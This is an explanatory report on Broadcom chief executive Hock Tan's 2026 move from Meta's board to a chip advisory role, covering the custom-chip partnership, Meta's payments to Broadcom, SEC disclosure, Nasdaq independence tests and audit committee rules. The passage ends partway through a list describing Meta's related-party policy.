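# Hock Tan's move from Meta's board to adviser on custom chips

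## Who is Hock Tan, and why was he on Meta's board?

Hock Tan is the president and chief executive of Broadcom, a US chip and software company. He sat on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, from February 2024 to May 2026. On April 14, 2026, the two companies extended a partnership in which Broadcom helps Meta build its own AI chips. They also announced that Tan would leave the board when his term expired at Meta's annual meeting and would advise Meta on its chips instead, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026). Meta held the meeting on May 27 (Meta, 2026). While Tan was a director, Meta's yearly payments to Broadcom rose from about $0.5 billion to about $2.3 billion.

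### Tan's career

Tan comes from Penang, Malaysia, and went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a scholarship in 1971. He earned two degrees in mechanical engineering there and later an MBA at Harvard. Meta (2024) listed his early jobs when it announced his appointment: management posts at PepsiCo and General Motors, five years at Hume Industries in Malaysia, four years at a Singapore venture capital fund, and two years as vice president of finance at the computer maker Commodore. He entered the chip business in 1994 at Integrated Circuit Systems, a Pennsylvania company that he led from 1999 to 2005.

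Tan took charge of what is now Broadcom in March 2006. It was then called Avago, and private equity investors had just split it off from Agilent Technologies in a $2.66 billion purchase. Tan expanded it by buying other companies, including several software businesses and the older Broadcom Corporation, whose name the group adopted. In March 2018, the US government blocked his largest attempted purchase, a $117 billion bid for the chip company Qualcomm. By 2025, Broadcom's yearly revenue was about $64 billion. Tan was still running the company in October 2026. That month, he likened many investors in AI to gamblers, according to *‘They are in a casino’* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

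### What Broadcom does for Meta

A company that runs AI on Meta's scale can buy general-purpose processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD, or have a chip designed for its own work. Custom chips are less flexible, but TechSpot notes that they can be cheaper and more efficient on a fixed set of tasks. Google turned to custom chips in 2015 and Amazon in 2018. Both rent out their chips through their cloud services, while Meta uses its own only internally.

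Meta calls its family of custom chips MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data; inference is running the finished model. In March 2026, Meta had hundreds of thousands of these chips doing inference for both ads and ordinary posts in its apps (Meta, 2026). Much of that work is ranking and recommendation, or choosing what each user sees and in what order. A newer version, MTIA 300, also trains the models that do the ranking, and is the first in the family built for that job (Krishnamurthy and Bland, *MTIA 300*, 2026). Meta intends the generations after it mainly for generative AI, which writes text and makes images.

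A saving might come from the design of Meta's chips. When a chatbot writes an answer, memory speed usually limits the chip more than arithmetic does. Meta therefore doubled the memory bandwidth between two successive generations, MTIA 400 and MTIA 450, according to its *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). Meta says makers of mainstream GPUs design first for training very large models, so a buyer who only wants inference pays for capacity it does not need. Meta called its own chips "much more cost efficient" for their intended purposes but did not quantify the saving.

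In the same post, Meta described MTIA as "homegrown" and "developed in close partnership with Broadcom". These descriptions can both be true, because Meta knows its own models and decides what the chip must be good at, while Broadcom supplies a ready platform for custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, and the engineering that turns a plan into a chip a factory can make. Meta (2026) named chip design, advanced packaging and networking as areas of joint work when it announced the extended partnership.

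Packaging matters because a modern AI chip is several pieces of silicon joined together. The MTIA 300, for instance, combines one computing piece, two networking pieces and several stacks of memory. Networking matters because no single chip is big enough for the work. Meta links 72 MTIA 400s in a rack to act as one system, and Broadcom's Ethernet products connect the larger clusters. Broadcom also manages production and delivers the chips, which contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, make in their own factories.

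Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, describes two kinds of purchases from Broadcom. Meta buys Broadcom's components, directly and through others, and it pays Broadcom for design, development and engineering. Paying for design work makes it harder for a customer to switch suppliers than buying components does. A chip often reaches production two years after its designers guessed what it would have to run, so a customer that changes partners midway could lose much of that time.

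### How he joined the board

Meta's board elected Tan on February 14, 2024, together with John Arnold, a former energy trader who had founded a hedge fund and now chaired a developer of high-voltage power lines. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said he wanted "directors with deep expertise in silicon and energy infrastructure" because Meta was trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Tan's expertise was in silicon. The two appointments brought the board to eleven members.

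Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that he had got to know Tan "as he informally advised me and the Meta team on our year of efficiency", according to *Broadcom’s Tan Hock Eng joins the Meta board* in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. The "year of efficiency" was Zuckerberg's name for 2023, when Meta laid off staff and cut costs. So Tan was an adviser before he was a director and, judging by this remark, he advised on how to run a leaner company. The remark does not mention chips, which fits Tan's career, since it owes at least as much to finance and acquisitions as to engineering.

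Two other directors took the same route. The investor Charles Songhurst and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, belonged to the Meta Advisory Group before they joined the board.

### What a director owes, and where the conflict lies

A board of directors supervises a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, and monitors the accounts and the main risks. It does not run the business from day to day. Meta's board met eight times in 2025. Its lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, told shareholders that it had overseen the company's AI strategy and the growth of its infrastructure, including "key strategic and financial transactions".

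US corporate law gives each director two main duties. The duty of care requires directors to prepare properly and decide on good information. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own and those of any other business they serve. Tan owed loyalty to Meta as a director, and to Broadcom as its chief executive and a member of its board. His duties to the two companies did not conflict on most of Meta's business, such as the safety of teenagers on Instagram, but they did on chip prices. A higher price is good for Broadcom and bad for Meta, so even an honest director in his position would have had this conflict.

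Tan's total compensation from Broadcom in 2025 was about $205 million. Meta paid him about $543,000 for that year's board service, most of it in stock.

The conflict goes beyond price, because directors also learn what management plans to build, how much it will spend and which other suppliers it is talking to. TechSpot reported that by the time of the April 2026 deal, Meta had signed large GPU agreements with Nvidia and AMD and begun a custom chip partnership with Arm. A director who heard those plans discussed would know how badly Meta needed Broadcom, which any supplier would want to know before a negotiation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029*, the deal was significant enough for Tan to leave the board, "ostensibly to avoid a conflict of interest".

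The law allows a company to buy from a director's business, but treats the purchase as a related-party transaction, a deal between a company and one of its insiders or a business in which an insider has a material interest. Insiders include directors, board candidates, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of the stock, and the close family of anyone in these groups. US rules require listed companies to disclose related-party transactions above $120,000.

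Most of the payments Meta disclosed under this heading for 2025 were small by its standards. It paid about $187,000 for business flights on its chief operating officer's plane and about $2.2 million for flights on Zuckerberg's. The Broadcom payments were about 130 times the next largest sum, which was $17.5 million in pay for an employee related to an executive officer.

Other directors ran companies that sold to Meta. Collison's Stripe processed payments for it, and Andrew Houston's Dropbox stored data. Meta described those purchases as ordinary business on standard terms. A chip designed for one customer has no standard terms, so it is harder for an outsider to tell whether the price was fair.

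The argument for such a seat is that few people know what Tan knows. Meta was about to commit billions of dollars to hardware, and managers who propose such spending need directors who can question it. It is hard to see who else on the board could have questioned spending on chips. Among the twelve candidates Meta put forward in 2026, after Tan had decided to leave, were the chief executives of a delivery service and a mixed martial arts league, a former energy trader, a venture capitalist and a retired management consultant. None of them had run a chip company. Tan also sees the market from the seller's side. In September 2026 he told analysts that Broadcom's forecast reflected tight supplies and the availability of data center sites, according to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026). A large buyer of chips would want to hear about both early.

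But Tan had already advised Meta in 2023 without a board seat. Becoming a director gave him a vote and regular access to the board's confidential papers, which are what make a supplier's presence awkward. One advantage of the seat was that it bound him to Meta by the duty of loyalty, which an informal adviser does not owe in the same way. On balance, Tan's scarce expertise was a strong reason to seek his advice, but less of a reason to give him a vote.

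### Who controls Meta

Meta's shareholders, unlike those at many companies, cannot vote out a director whose outside ties they dislike without Zuckerberg's support. Each Class A share, the kind the public buys, carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. On April 1, 2026, there were about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, for a total of roughly 5.62 billion votes. Zuckerberg controlled nearly all of the Class B stock, which gave him about 3.42 billion votes, or 60.8%, with around 13.5% of the shares. Funds affiliated with BlackRock held almost 158 million shares and had 2.8% of the votes.

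Some shareholders want to end this arrangement. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, contains a proposal to phase out the extra votes within seven years, or over another period the board can justify. When a proposal on the two share classes came up again in 2026, Meta's board advised shareholders to reject it, arguing that the structure lets the company focus on the long term.

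Meta counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares are listed, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee, or an independent process for choosing board candidates, but Meta has all three anyway. Only a committee of independent directors can recommend candidates, so Zuckerberg does not formally pick them, although he can outvote all other shareholders when they stand for election. Nasdaq still requires every member of a controlled company's audit committee to be independent, and Tan sat on Meta's audit committee.

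Zuckerberg is Meta's largest shareholder, and an overpriced chip contract would cost him more than it would cost any other investor, so he had good reason to bargain hard with Broadcom. But the other shareholders can't outvote him, so the other directors are the main check on his decisions, including how much Meta spends on AI hardware. As a director, Tan was supposed to help provide that check, even though his own company's sales depended partly on how much Zuckerberg decided to spend.

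## What did Meta and Broadcom announce and file in April 2026?

Meta reported Tan's decision to leave its board in a regulatory filing, and explained it in a press release with Broadcom on the same day. Two days later, Zuckerberg told shareholders that Tan was "retiring". The events ran as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, April 8 | Tan and another director, Tracey Travis, tell Meta that they will not stand for reelection |
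| Tuesday, April 14 | Meta files an 8-K on both decisions. Meta and Broadcom announce a larger chip partnership and Tan's new role as adviser |
| Thursday, April 16 | Meta issues its proxy statement, with twelve candidates for the board |
| Wednesday, May 27 | Meta holds its annual meeting, and both directors' terms end |

### The filing of April 14

An 8-K is a short report in which a US listed company discloses certain events soon after they happen, rather than in its next quarterly or annual report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, divides the form into numbered items by type of event. Item 5.02 covers the arrival and departure of directors and senior officers. Companies have four business days to file for most items, according to *How to Read an 8-K*, by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy.

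Meta filed on Tuesday, April 14, the last day allowed. The deadline was four business days after Tan and Travis gave notice on Wednesday, April 8.

In its *Form 8-K* (2026), Meta wrote that Tan and Travis had notified it on April 8 "of their decision not to stand for re-election" at the 2026 annual meeting, and that both would serve until then. Meta gave no reason in the filing for either decision and did not mention that Tan would become an adviser. It also did not mention Broadcom, the major supplier that Tan ran. Meta reported nothing under the form's Item 1.01, which covers material agreements outside the ordinary course of business.

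The rules did not require further disclosure. When a director declines to stand for re-election, the company must disclose when the election will take place, and staff guidance from the SEC (2017) allows it to say "at the registrant's next annual meeting". Item 5.02 also requires companies to report new directors and senior officers, but not new advisers.

Meta had been just as brief four months earlier, when Dina Powell McCormick left the board. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports her departure in one sentence and gives no reason. She too became an adviser to Meta, and then its president, according to her biography in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), but the 8-K does not mention an adviser role either. Leaving out Tan's next role therefore looks like Meta's ordinary practice, and is weak evidence that the company wanted to hide anything, especially since it announced the role publicly on the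 same day.

### What Item 5.02 requires

Item 5.02 requires much more disclosure when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. The company must briefly describe the disagreement and, as *How to Read an 8-K* explains, attach any letter the director has written about leaving. The filing must also list the director's committee seats, according to *Disclosure Obligations for Director*, a legal reference text. Companies report these departures under paragraph (a) of the item and other departures under paragraph (b).

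Meta used paragraph (b). It described no disagreement, attached no letter and listed no committee seats. If Meta filed correctly, neither Tan nor Travis left because of a disagreement of this kind. But a company could file the same two sentences about a director who left because of a lack of time or a conflict of interest that had grown too large.

The filing also doesn't show whose idea Tan's departure from the board was. A company does not have to file an 8-K just because it decides not to renominate a director. It does have to file one if the director tells it that he refuses to stand for re-election, and under SEC guidance this applies "whether or not in response to an offer" of nomination. Tan's notice would therefore have required an 8-K even if Meta had not wanted him to stay.

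It also does not show when he decided. Under the same guidance, the four days run from notice of a decision, even if the notice is oral or conditional. A company does not have to disclose that a director is considering or discussing leaving. Whether a discussion amounts to a decision depends on the facts of each case, and Mondaq's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* warns that director resignations are less clear-cut than the item suggests.

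Tan is unlikely to have decided to leave before the deal was negotiated, even though he gave notice six days before it became public. Companies do not normally negotiate a deal for several generations of custom chips in six days. Tan was already expecting much larger volumes in March, when he told analysts that Broadcom would "scale to multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond" with Meta's next chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026). Tan and Meta could have discussed his seat throughout the negotiations without having to disclose it.

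The date of the notice may simply reflect Meta's proxy schedule. Meta was about to issue its proxy statement, which had to name the board candidates, so a director who did not want to run again needed to say so by early April, whatever his reasons.

### The announcement of the same day

On April 14, Meta and Broadcom announced that they had extended their partnership through 2029, with a first commitment of more than 1 gigawatt of chips. In their joint press release, they attributed Tan's departure from Meta's board to "the scale of this expanded partnership" and said he would advise Meta on its chip roadmap and infrastructure investments. The 8-K gave neither the reason nor his new role.

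Meta published nearly the same wording in its newsroom under the heading "Hock Tan Transition to Advisor". It also thanked Tan, calling him "a valued voice" on the board who had used his knowledge of silicon and systems architecture "to advise Meta". That phrase is a slightly odd description of a director's work, but it fits his earlier role as an informal adviser.

Meta cited the size of the contract but did not explain why that meant Tan should leave its board, and its newsroom post did not use the phrase "conflict of interest." A conflict of interest is still by far the most natural explanation, but it is an inference from Meta's wording.

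Meta's newsroom post says Tan "will transition off" the board but gives no date for his departure and doesn't mention the annual meeting or the end of his term. Someone who read the post but not the 8-K could easily have thought that he was leaving at once. The post also quotes Tan as chief executive of Broadcom, saying "we are pleased to expand our strategic collaboration with Meta". He was still a director of Meta, Broadcom's customer, at the time.

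In the Reuters article *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions*, Babu (2026) wrote that Tan would leave the board "as part of the deal". This could mean that the contract required him to leave, or only that the companies announced the two things together. The newsroom post better supports the second reading, because Meta presented the move there as a response to the size of the partnership. In the 8-K, Meta described the move as Tan's own decision. These accounts are compatible, because a director can decide to leave after seeing that a deal will make his position awkward.

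SiliconANGLE reported that Tan would offer input "only" on Meta's future custom chip strategy. Meta described a broader role, saying it also expected him to "help shape the future of our infrastructure investments". The difference matters because Meta's infrastructure includes processors from Broadcom's competitors, as well as data centers.

### Tracey Travis's departure

Meta gave no comparable explanation for the departure of Travis, a former Estée Lauder chief financial officer who had been on the board since 2020. Babu reported her decision to leave "separately" from the chip deal and SiliconANGLE called it a second departure, but neither gave a reason or linked it to Broadcom.

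Meta named Tan and the other departing director in the same sentence of the 8-K, but this shows only that they gave notice on the same day. That is not surprising, since the proxy statement was due about a week later. Meta's filings do not include her reasons for leaving.

### The proxy statement and the annual meeting

Zuckerberg opened the April 16 proxy statement with a letter to shareholders. He thanked Powell McCormick, Tan and Travis for "their distinguished service" and wrote that Tan and Travis "will be retiring from our board when their terms conclude". He also described Powell McCormick's new job in Meta's management, but did not mention Tan's new role as an adviser. "Retiring" here meant giving up a board seat, and Tan continued to run Broadcom.

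Meta also reported in the proxy statement that the board had cut its size from fourteen seats to twelve, effective on the date of the annual meeting. All twelve candidates were already directors, so Meta brought in nobody to replace Tan or Travis. The board can set its own size by resolution, so it did not need shareholders to approve the cut.

The board did, however, have to fill Tan's and Travis's places on the audit and privacy committee, because they were two of its three members and Nasdaq requires an audit committee to have at least three. It appointed Peggy Alford and John Arnold, the former energy trader, effective in May 2026. Nancy Killefer, a former McKinsey consultant, remained chair. Alford is eBay's chief financial officer, and Meta counts her as a financial expert under SEC rules, so her background is close to Travis's.

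Meta held its annual meeting online on May 27. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) records that Tan and Travis retired from the board and that the company acknowledged their service.

A company must report the votes at its annual meeting in another 8-K, under Item 5.07, within four business days. Counting from Thursday, May 28, Meta had until Tuesday, June 2. Item 5.07 covers voting results, and Tan was not a candidate, so it did not require Meta to report his departure or his work as an adviser.

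### Did Tan resign in April?

Some reports condensed this sequence inaccurately. GMT8 Press' *Broadcom and Meta expand cooperation to advance exabyte-level AI infrastructure deployment* (2026) reported that Tan "will resign" from the board. Tom's Hardware and Bloomberg described him as departing in their April headlines, although Bloomberg explained in its article that he would leave when his term expired. Ubirata Online was more careful, reporting that Tan had told Meta the week before that he had decided not to stand for re-election.

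Tan gave notice of his decision in April but stayed on Meta's board until his term ended on May 27, seven weeks after his notice and six weeks after the companies announced the deal. He therefore did not step down in April, and he did not resign, which would have meant giving up his seat before the term was over. Powell McCormick did resign, telling Meta in December 2025 that she was leaving the board "effective immediately".

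Tan remained a director for the six weeks after he announced his departure, so he kept his vote and owed Meta the same duties of care and loyalty as before. During that time, the board was still soliciting support for its positions on ten shareholder proposals.

Tan was also still on the audit and privacy committee when Meta issued the proxy statement, and his replacements were not due to start until May. The committee's duties include reviewing Meta's quarterly accounts with management and the outside auditor, and reviewing related-party transactions, such as Meta's purchases from Broadcom. Quartr lists Meta's first-quarter results at the end of April, so the review of those accounts fell within Tan's remaining time on the committee.

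Hock Tan was chief executive of the seller, Broadcom, and a director of the buyer, Meta, when the companies agreed to expand their partnership. He stayed on Meta's board for six weeks after they announced it. His departure could keep him out of later board decisions about the partnership, but he held both roles while the companies were negotiating.

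## How much did Meta pay Broadcom, and did Tan still count as independent?

Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, the year before Tan joined its board. The board still counted him as an independent director in April 2026. Nasdaq's rules allowed this because they cap such payments at a share of the supplier's revenue, and Broadcom's revenue is very large.

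### What Meta disclosed

| Calendar year | Paid to Broadcom | Where Meta disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $500 million | Filing on Tan's appointment, February 2024, and 2024 proxy statement |
| 2024 | About $987 million | 2025 proxy statement |
| 2025 | About $2.3 billion | 2026 proxy statement |

Meta disclosed in the filing that announced Tan's appointment that it had paid Broadcom about $500 million for components in 2023. Reuters reported the figure the same day in Deka (2024), *Meta paid about $500 million to Broadcom for components in 2023*. In its proxy statement two months later, Meta (2024) put the sum at $500.4 million.

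Each total includes design and engineering work as well as components Meta bought directly and indirectly. Meta has never broken down the totals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from custom chips and how much came from other products, such as networking parts.

"Indirectly" presumably means that a maker of servers or network equipment buys a Broadcom part and builds it into a machine for Meta. Meta describes its total as the amount "paid to Broadcom under these arrangements" and does not explain whether this includes what those makers paid. If it doesn't, Meta's business was worth more to Broadcom than the table shows.

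Meta's payments to Broadcom roughly doubled from 2023, before Tan joined the board, to 2024, and rose another 133% in 2025. Meta was expanding its AI hardware in general and also signed large agreements with Nvidia and AMD, whose chief executives were not on its board, so the increase is not good evidence that Tan's seat brought Broadcom business. But the conflict of interest was much larger when he left than when the board first judged it.

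### Why Meta had to publish the figures

The $120,000 disclosure rule for related-party transactions is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must include in their filings. It covers both direct and indirect interests. Tan's interest was indirect because he ran the company that sold chips to Meta.

The item covers everything since the start of the company's last fiscal year, so Meta's 2024 proxy statement included payments from 2023, when Tan was not yet a director. Shareholders would not have had the Broadcom total without Tan's seat on the board. The related-party section has no such total for Nvidia or AMD because no Meta insider ran either company.

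Item 404 requires a company to report a related-party deal above $120,000. It does not require the price to be fair, and exceeding the threshold does not in itself make a director no longer independent. Meta's payments to Broadcom in 2025 were about 19,000 times the threshold.

The rule also covers transactions a company is currently proposing. Meta issued its 2026 proxy statement two days after it announced the extended chip partnership, but the related-party section describes only the existing arrangements and the 2025 total, with no estimate for 2026. Meta may have considered the extension part of those arrangements. Shareholders could read about the extension in the press release, but they had no dollar figure for it.

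### Nasdaq's 5% test

Under Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2), a director counts as independent only if the board decides that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. The rule also lists relationships that disqualify a director whatever the board thinks.

One of these applies to people like Tan. A director is not independent if he is an executive officer of an organization that the company paid more than a set limit for property or services in the current fiscal year or any of the past three. The limit is 5% of the recipient's consolidated gross revenue for that year or $200,000, whichever is more. The same test applies if the director's organization is a large customer of the company.

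Meta's payments to Broadcom are measured against Broadcom's revenue, not Meta's, because Broadcom is the recipient. The $200,000 figure matters only for businesses with revenue below $4 million. For larger businesses, the test roughly measures how much the director's business depends on the company whose board he sits on.

| Year | Broadcom's revenue | 5% limit | Paid by Meta | Share of revenue |
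|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $35.8 billion | $1.79 billion | $0.50 billion | 1.4% |
| 2024 | $51.6 billion | $2.58 billion | $0.99 billion | 1.9% |
| 2025 | $63.9 billion | $3.19 billion | $2.3 billion | 3.6% |

Tan passed in all three years. In 2025, Meta could have paid Broadcom almost $900 million more before he failed.

The years in the table do not match exactly, because Meta's fiscal year is the calendar year and Broadcom's ends around the start of November. Meta's payments in the last two months of 2025 therefore fall in Broadcom's fiscal 2026. This does not change the result, since the 2025 payments equal about 4.5% of even Broadcom's much lower fiscal 2024 revenue.

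Broadcom's growth helped Tan pass Nasdaq's independence test. Broadcom's revenue rose 44% in fiscal 2024, mostly because it had bought the software company VMware in November 2023. That purchase raised the limit on Meta's payments by hundreds of millions of dollars, although it had nothing to do with Meta's chips and did not reduce Tan's interest in selling them. Meta's payments equaled about 6% of the roughly $37 billion in revenue from Broadcom's chip business in fiscal 2025, but Nasdaq counts the revenue of the whole group.

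The result also depended on where Meta lists its shares. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sets the limit at the greater of $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* Under that test, Tan would have passed narrowly for 2024, when the limit would have been about $1.03 billion, and failed clearly for 2025, when it would have been about $1.28 billion. So with the same contracts, he could not have counted as independent in April 2026 if Meta had been listed on the NYSE. The two exchanges have similar aims, but their rules give different results in his case, which is a reason not to read too much into a pass on either.

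### Would the new deal have put him over the limit?

When Tan gave notice on April 8, 2026, nobody knew what Broadcom's revenue for the year would be. Broadcom had reported about $19.3 billion for the quarter that ended on February 1 and forecast about $22 billion for the next one. Doubling the total for those two quarters gives a rough estimate of $83 billion for the year, and a limit of about $4.1 billion. Broadcom was growing quickly, so the real limit was likely to be higher. Every additional $10 billion of revenue would raise it by $500 million.

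To reach $4.1 billion, Meta's payments would have had to grow by about 80% in 2026. They had grown faster than that in each of the two previous years:

- If they grew by 97% again, as in 2024, Meta would pay about $4.5 billion, and Broadcom would need about $91 billion of revenue to keep Tan under the limit.
- If they grew by 133% again, as in 2025, Meta would pay about $5.4 billion, and Broadcom would need about $107 billion.

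The expanded deal could therefore plausibly have put Tan over the limit in 2026. A new term on the board would have run into 2027, and he had told analysts that volumes for Meta would reach multiple gigawatts that year. He would thus have been more likely to exceed the limit in 2027, unless Broadcom's sales to its other AI customers grew just as fast. Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the arrangement who expected a rollout worth billions of dollars, but gave no yearly amounts.

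The independence test looks back three fiscal years, so a director whose company received payments above the limit in 2026 could not count as independent again until 2030, even if the company stopped selling to Meta.

All of this is inference, since neither Meta nor Broadcom gave the 5% test as a reason for Tan's departure. They cited the scale of the partnership, which could equally reflect concern about the limit or a general concern about the conflict of interest. Meta has not yet published its payments for 2026.

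### The stricter test for the audit committee

Tan also had to pass a second test because he served on Meta's audit committee. Meta put him on it as soon as he joined the board, according to a summary of the appointment filing by the brokerage Futu. He was still on its successor, the audit and privacy committee, in April 2026.

The second test comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act directed the SEC to set standards for audit committees. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* required the exchanges to prohibit the listing of any company that did not comply. The text of the standards, known as Rule 10A-3, is in *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

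Under Rule 10A-3, a member of an audit committee may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, directly or indirectly, except for service on the board and its committees. The SEC declined to exempt small sums, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. A member also may not be an affiliate of the company, which mainly excludes people who control it or help to run it, and Tan did neither at Meta.

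The ban on indirect fees did not cover the billions Meta paid Broadcom, even though Tan ran Broadcom. Apart from payments to close family, the rule covers payments to a firm only if the director is a partner or executive officer there and the firm provides accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services to the company. Broadcom sells components and engineering, which are not on that list. If Tan had run a law firm or an investment bank, its fees from Meta would have counted as his, and he could not have sat on the committee.

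Broadcom's engineering work probably doesn't count as consulting, even though Meta is partly paying Broadcom to work out how to build a chip. The other businesses on the SEC's list all sell professional advice, while Broadcom's design work leads to a product that Meta buys. The SEC left ordinary commercial suppliers to the exchanges' tests, such as Nasdaq's 5% limit. Meta's board determined that the members of its audit and privacy committee met the SEC's standard, and that conclusion looks correct.

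Together, the two rules are a little strange. Meta could pay Tan's company $2.3 billion in a year and he could still sit on the committee that helps oversee Meta's accounts. But if Meta had paid him $1 for personal advice about chips, he would have had to leave it.

For the same reason, Tan could not have kept his committee seat as a paid adviser. Any payment for advice on Meta's chip roadmap, in cash or stock, would be an advisory fee. Nasdaq has a looser rule for the board as a whole. A director who receives more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months, other than for board service, does not count as independent for the next three years. Tan could have advised Meta for free and stayed on the committee without breaking either rule, as long as Broadcom remained under the 5% limit.

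### The condition in Meta's privacy order

Unlike most audit committees, Meta's has to meet a condition set by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, as well as the SEC's and the exchange's standards. In 2019, the company, then called Facebook, settled the FTC's charges over its handling of user data by paying a $5 billion penalty and accepting an order that requires a committee of independent directors to oversee its privacy program.

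In June 2025, Meta replaced its separate audit and privacy committees with a single audit and privacy committee, so its members now have to satisfy three sets of requirements. Meta wrote in its 2026 proxy statement that each member "meets the independence requirements under our FTC consent order", in addition to the SEC and Nasdaq standards. Members also have to meet baseline requirements in privacy and compliance. Only the compensation, nominating and governance committee can recommend that the board appoint or remove them.

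Strictly, Meta's statement about the order applies to the members as of the annual meeting, after Alford and Arnold had replaced Tan and Travis. But Tan would have had to meet the same condition while he served.

Tan's position as a supplier also raises a question under the FTC order, which sought directors who could check Zuckerberg on privacy. A chip supplier has no obvious stake in how Meta handles user data, but he has a reason to stay on good terms with Zuckerberg, who decides how many chips to buy, and might therefore hesitate to confront him on any subject. There is no public evidence that Tan held back, but an outsider would have trouble finding any because Meta's board meets in private.

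### What losing independence would have meant

As a controlled company, Meta is exempt from some Nasdaq rules, such as the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. It must still follow both Nasdaq's and the SEC's rules on audit committees. The exemptions also do not affect disclosure under Item 404 or the FTC's order, because Nasdaq cannot waive another authority's requirements.

If Broadcom had gone over the 5% limit, Tan would have had to leave the audit and privacy committee, but he could have stayed on the board. In April 2026, thirteen of Meta's fourteen directors counted as independent, all except Zuckerberg. If Tan had not counted, there would have been twelve, still far more than a majority.

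Nasdaq's rules allow some exceptions, but they probably would not have helped Tan. A committee member who loses independence for reasons outside his reasonable control can stay until the next annual meeting or for a year, whichever is sooner, but a contract with Tan's own company would be hard to describe as outside his control. In exceptional cases, a board may also let one director who fails Nasdaq's independence test serve on the audit committee for up to two years, if he still passes the SEC's. Meta would have had to explain publicly why it needed the head of its chip supplier on the committee, and the FTC's condition would still have applied.

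This weakens the theory that the 5% limit drove Tan off the board. If the limit had been the only problem, Meta could have moved him off the committee and kept his vote and his advice. The limit may still have contributed. Tan would have been less useful as a director, and more awkward to defend to shareholders, if Meta had to list him as not independent and he had to stay out of a growing share of the board's most expensive decisions.

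### What the board decided

Other facts can still rule out a director who passes the numerical tests for independence, and the board has to make its own judgment, according to Securities Lawyer 101. Meta's compensation, nominating and governance committee reviews the outside directors' independence at least once a year and makes recommendations to the full board, which decides.

In 2026, the board determined that the payments to Broadcom "do not interfere with Mr. Tan's exercise of independent judgment". It had used the same sentence in 2024, when the yearly payments were less than a quarter as large. Meta wrote that the board had taken into account "all relevant facts and circumstances" but did not list them. It also did not publish Broadcom's share of revenue or mention the 5% limit, though a shareholder could calculate that share from public figures.

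Meta gave much better reasons for counting another director, Robert Kimmitt, as independent. His law firm, WilmerHale, does legal work for Meta, and Meta disclosed that its fees came to less than 4% of the firm's revenue in 2025, close to Broadcom's 3.6%. But Meta also said that Kimmitt is not a partner, receives no pay linked to those fees, does not work on Meta's cases and has no influence over which lawyers Meta hires. It could not have written anything similar about Tan, because he was Broadcom's chief executive and his job included winning business from customers like Meta.

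Meta's committee hired a search firm to help find new directors in 2024, but management identified Tan and Arnold as candidates, according to Meta. This is common and broke no rule. Still, the managers Tan was supposed to supervise had proposed him, and they were already buying from his company. In the same document, Meta listed the addition of "two new independent directors" among its recent governance improvements. It said many of those improvements came out of discussions with shareholders, whose topics included director independence.

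The board's finding that Tan was independent is defensible under Nasdaq's definition. He was not an employee of Meta, and Broadcom did not depend on Meta for its survival. Most of a director's work has nothing to do with chips, and on that work he may well have been as independent as any other Meta director. He also needed a director's fee less than almost any other director in the country, so the fee was unlikely to buy his agreement.

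Tan still had a conflict despite this finding, because he owed duties to both companies. That was true whether Meta's share of Broadcom's revenue was 1.4% or 3.6%. The 5% test measures how much Broadcom needed Meta, so a supplier that large can pass it with a contract worth billions. A firm with $10 million of revenue would fail it with a $600,000 contract, though its chief executive would have no more reason to want a good price.

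The board published its finding on April 16, two days after Meta and Broadcom had cited the scale of their partnership as the reason for Tan's departure. Both statements can be true, because the board judged the arrangements in place at the time, while the companies were referring to a much larger deal that had just begun.

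## How was the conflict of interest handled while he was a director?

In April 2026, Tan was one of three members of Meta's audit and privacy committee, which reviews the company's related-party transactions. The other two were Nancy Killefer, who chaired it, and Tracey Travis. By far the largest of those transactions were with Tan's company, Broadcom. Under Meta's written policy, either the member with the conflict recuses himself or another committee takes over the review. Meta did not report in its 2026 proxy statement which of these happened with Broadcom.

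The proxy statement also contains the committee's report on Meta's 2025 accounts, issued in the names of Killefer, Tan and Travis. They had discussed the audited accounts with management and the outside auditor, and they recommended that the board include the accounts in the annual report. Their recommendation covered the accounts as a whole, not any one supplier's bills, but Meta had paid the company Tan ran about $2.3 billion that year.

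### How the policy works

Meta summarizes its related-party policy in the proxy statement. The steps are:

1. Anyone who wants Meta to make a deal with an insider must first take it to the legal department.
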